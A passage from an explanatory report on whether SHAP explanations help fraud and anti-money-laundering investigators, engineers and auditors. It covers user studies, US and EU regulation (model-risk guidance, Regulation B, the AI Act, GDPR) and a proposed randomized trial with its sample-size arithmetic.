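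Explanations can also show how money moved instead of listing features. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared feature-based explanations with ones that traced paths between accounts. They rated the paths higher and said that feature lists left them to work out a suspect's intentions for themselves. The comparison measured their ratings rather than their decisions, and some of the statistics look wrong. One comparison has a t-value of −2.298 and a reported p-value below 0.001, which is impossible at any sample size.

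### Finding faults in a detector

SHAP is better suited to debugging a model than to investigating alerts, but none of these experiments asked people to debug one. An engineer wants to know why the detector gave a score, while an investigator wants to know whether a customer is honest, and SHAP's calculation is closer to the engineer's question. The engineer can also test a suspicion by changing the model and measuring what happens. A misleading explanation may then waste the engineer's time, but it need not lead the bank to block a customer's card.

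SHAP can still make a bad model look acceptable. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people to trust biased models. The census model that Frye and colleagues adjusted shows how interventional values could have the same effect.

Researchers could run a useful experiment by planting known faults in some copies of a detector, such as a column that reveals the fraud label or a feed that has stopped updating. Engineers would look for the faults with and without SHAP, and the researchers would count the faults found, the false leads followed and the hours taken.

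### What the rules ask for

Papers on fraud detection often give regulation as the reason for using SHAP. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, for example, Uddin and Aziz cite two US supervisory documents from 2011, SR 11-7 and OCC Bulletin 2011-12. They argue that a detector is "not deployable" from a compliance standpoint if it cannot explain why it flagged a transaction.

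On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its own earlier guidance.

The new guidance covers fraud detectors, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates. But it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from managing model risk poorly.

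The guidance does not require an explanation for each alert. Its validation section mentions "interpretability measures", without naming a method, as one way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate, along with comparing it to other models. A bank could use SHAP for this, but it would also need to compare the detector's outputs with real outcomes and monitor its performance over time. The same principles apply to scores bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

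The guidance does not cover generative AI. In a system like the one for money mules, it would apply to the LightGBM detector but not to the language model that writes the narratives. The agencies let each bank decide what controls such tools need.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses a credit application to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them how to request those reasons. Most card-fraud alerts require no such notice, because Regulation B does not generally treat refusing a single card payment as refusing a credit application. The duty can apply if a fraud score leads the bank to refuse a loan or close a credit account.

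The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way to choose the reasons for a credit denial from the applicant's score. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two comparisons can give different reasons. The commentary does not endorse SHAP, but a lender that uses SHAP to choose reasons has to make a similar choice when it selects the background data.

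The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so they must meet requirements for transparency and human oversight. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank that also used its fraud score to judge creditworthiness could lose that exception.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, can still entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of a decision that a computer makes without human involvement, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An automatic block on an account might qualify, but an alert that an investigator properly reviews usually would not.

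A SHAP chart alone probably would not give a customer meaningful information. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts think explanations under the GDPR should provide, participants found the SHAP charts confusing and disagreed about how useful they were. Some thought a chart could at least show customers where to inquire further. One said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

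An auditor also needs more than attributions. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) defines auditability as being able to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and decision rules contributed to an outcome. SHAP explains only the model's output, so the bank also has to record the model version, the background data, the threshold, what the investigator saw and why they made the final decision.

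### A trial that could settle the matter

A bank could test whether explanations help its investigators by randomly assigning alerts to three conditions: the score alone, the score with exact SHAP values, and the score with approximate ones. The detector should be a sum of trees so that TreeSHAP can compute the exact values. A sampling estimator would compute the approximate values for the same detector, value function and background data, using as many model evaluations as the bank could run for a stacked ensemble. The screens should be identical apart from the explanation.

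Each analyst should work in all three conditions, in random order, after training with feedback. The alerts should be past payments since confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate, in their natural proportions, and analysts should be able to escalate them. The main measures would be the money lost through wrong decisions, the share of fraud caught, the share of legitimate payments declined and the review time, with time spent on escalations reported separately.

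The trial would have to be much larger than earlier ones. If analysts catch 49 percent of fraud with the score alone, as in 2022, the bank would need about 1,560 frauds per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point improvement. At a fraud rate of 15 percent, that means 10,400 alerts per condition, or about 31,000 reviews across three conditions. At a minute each, the reviews would take about 520 hours, or 26 hours for each of 20 analysts. Large differences between analysts would increase the number of reviews needed.

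Comparing exact with approximate explanations is harder because the main reasons will often be the same in both. If the estimator put the wrong reason first in one alert in six, and this lowered accuracy on those alerts by five points, overall accuracy would fall by less than one point, which even this trial would probably not detect. The bank should compute both explanations for a large pool of alerts beforehand, include extra alerts on which they disagree, and reweight the results to match the normal mix of alerts.

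A fourth condition with random features would show whether any benefit comes from the content of the explanation or just from having one on the screen. If exact values improve decisions and approximate ones do not, the bank has a reason to use more computation or choose a detector that TreeSHAP can explain. If both help equally, the approximate values are good enough. If neither helps, the bank can remove SHAP from the investigators' screens and keep it for engineers.
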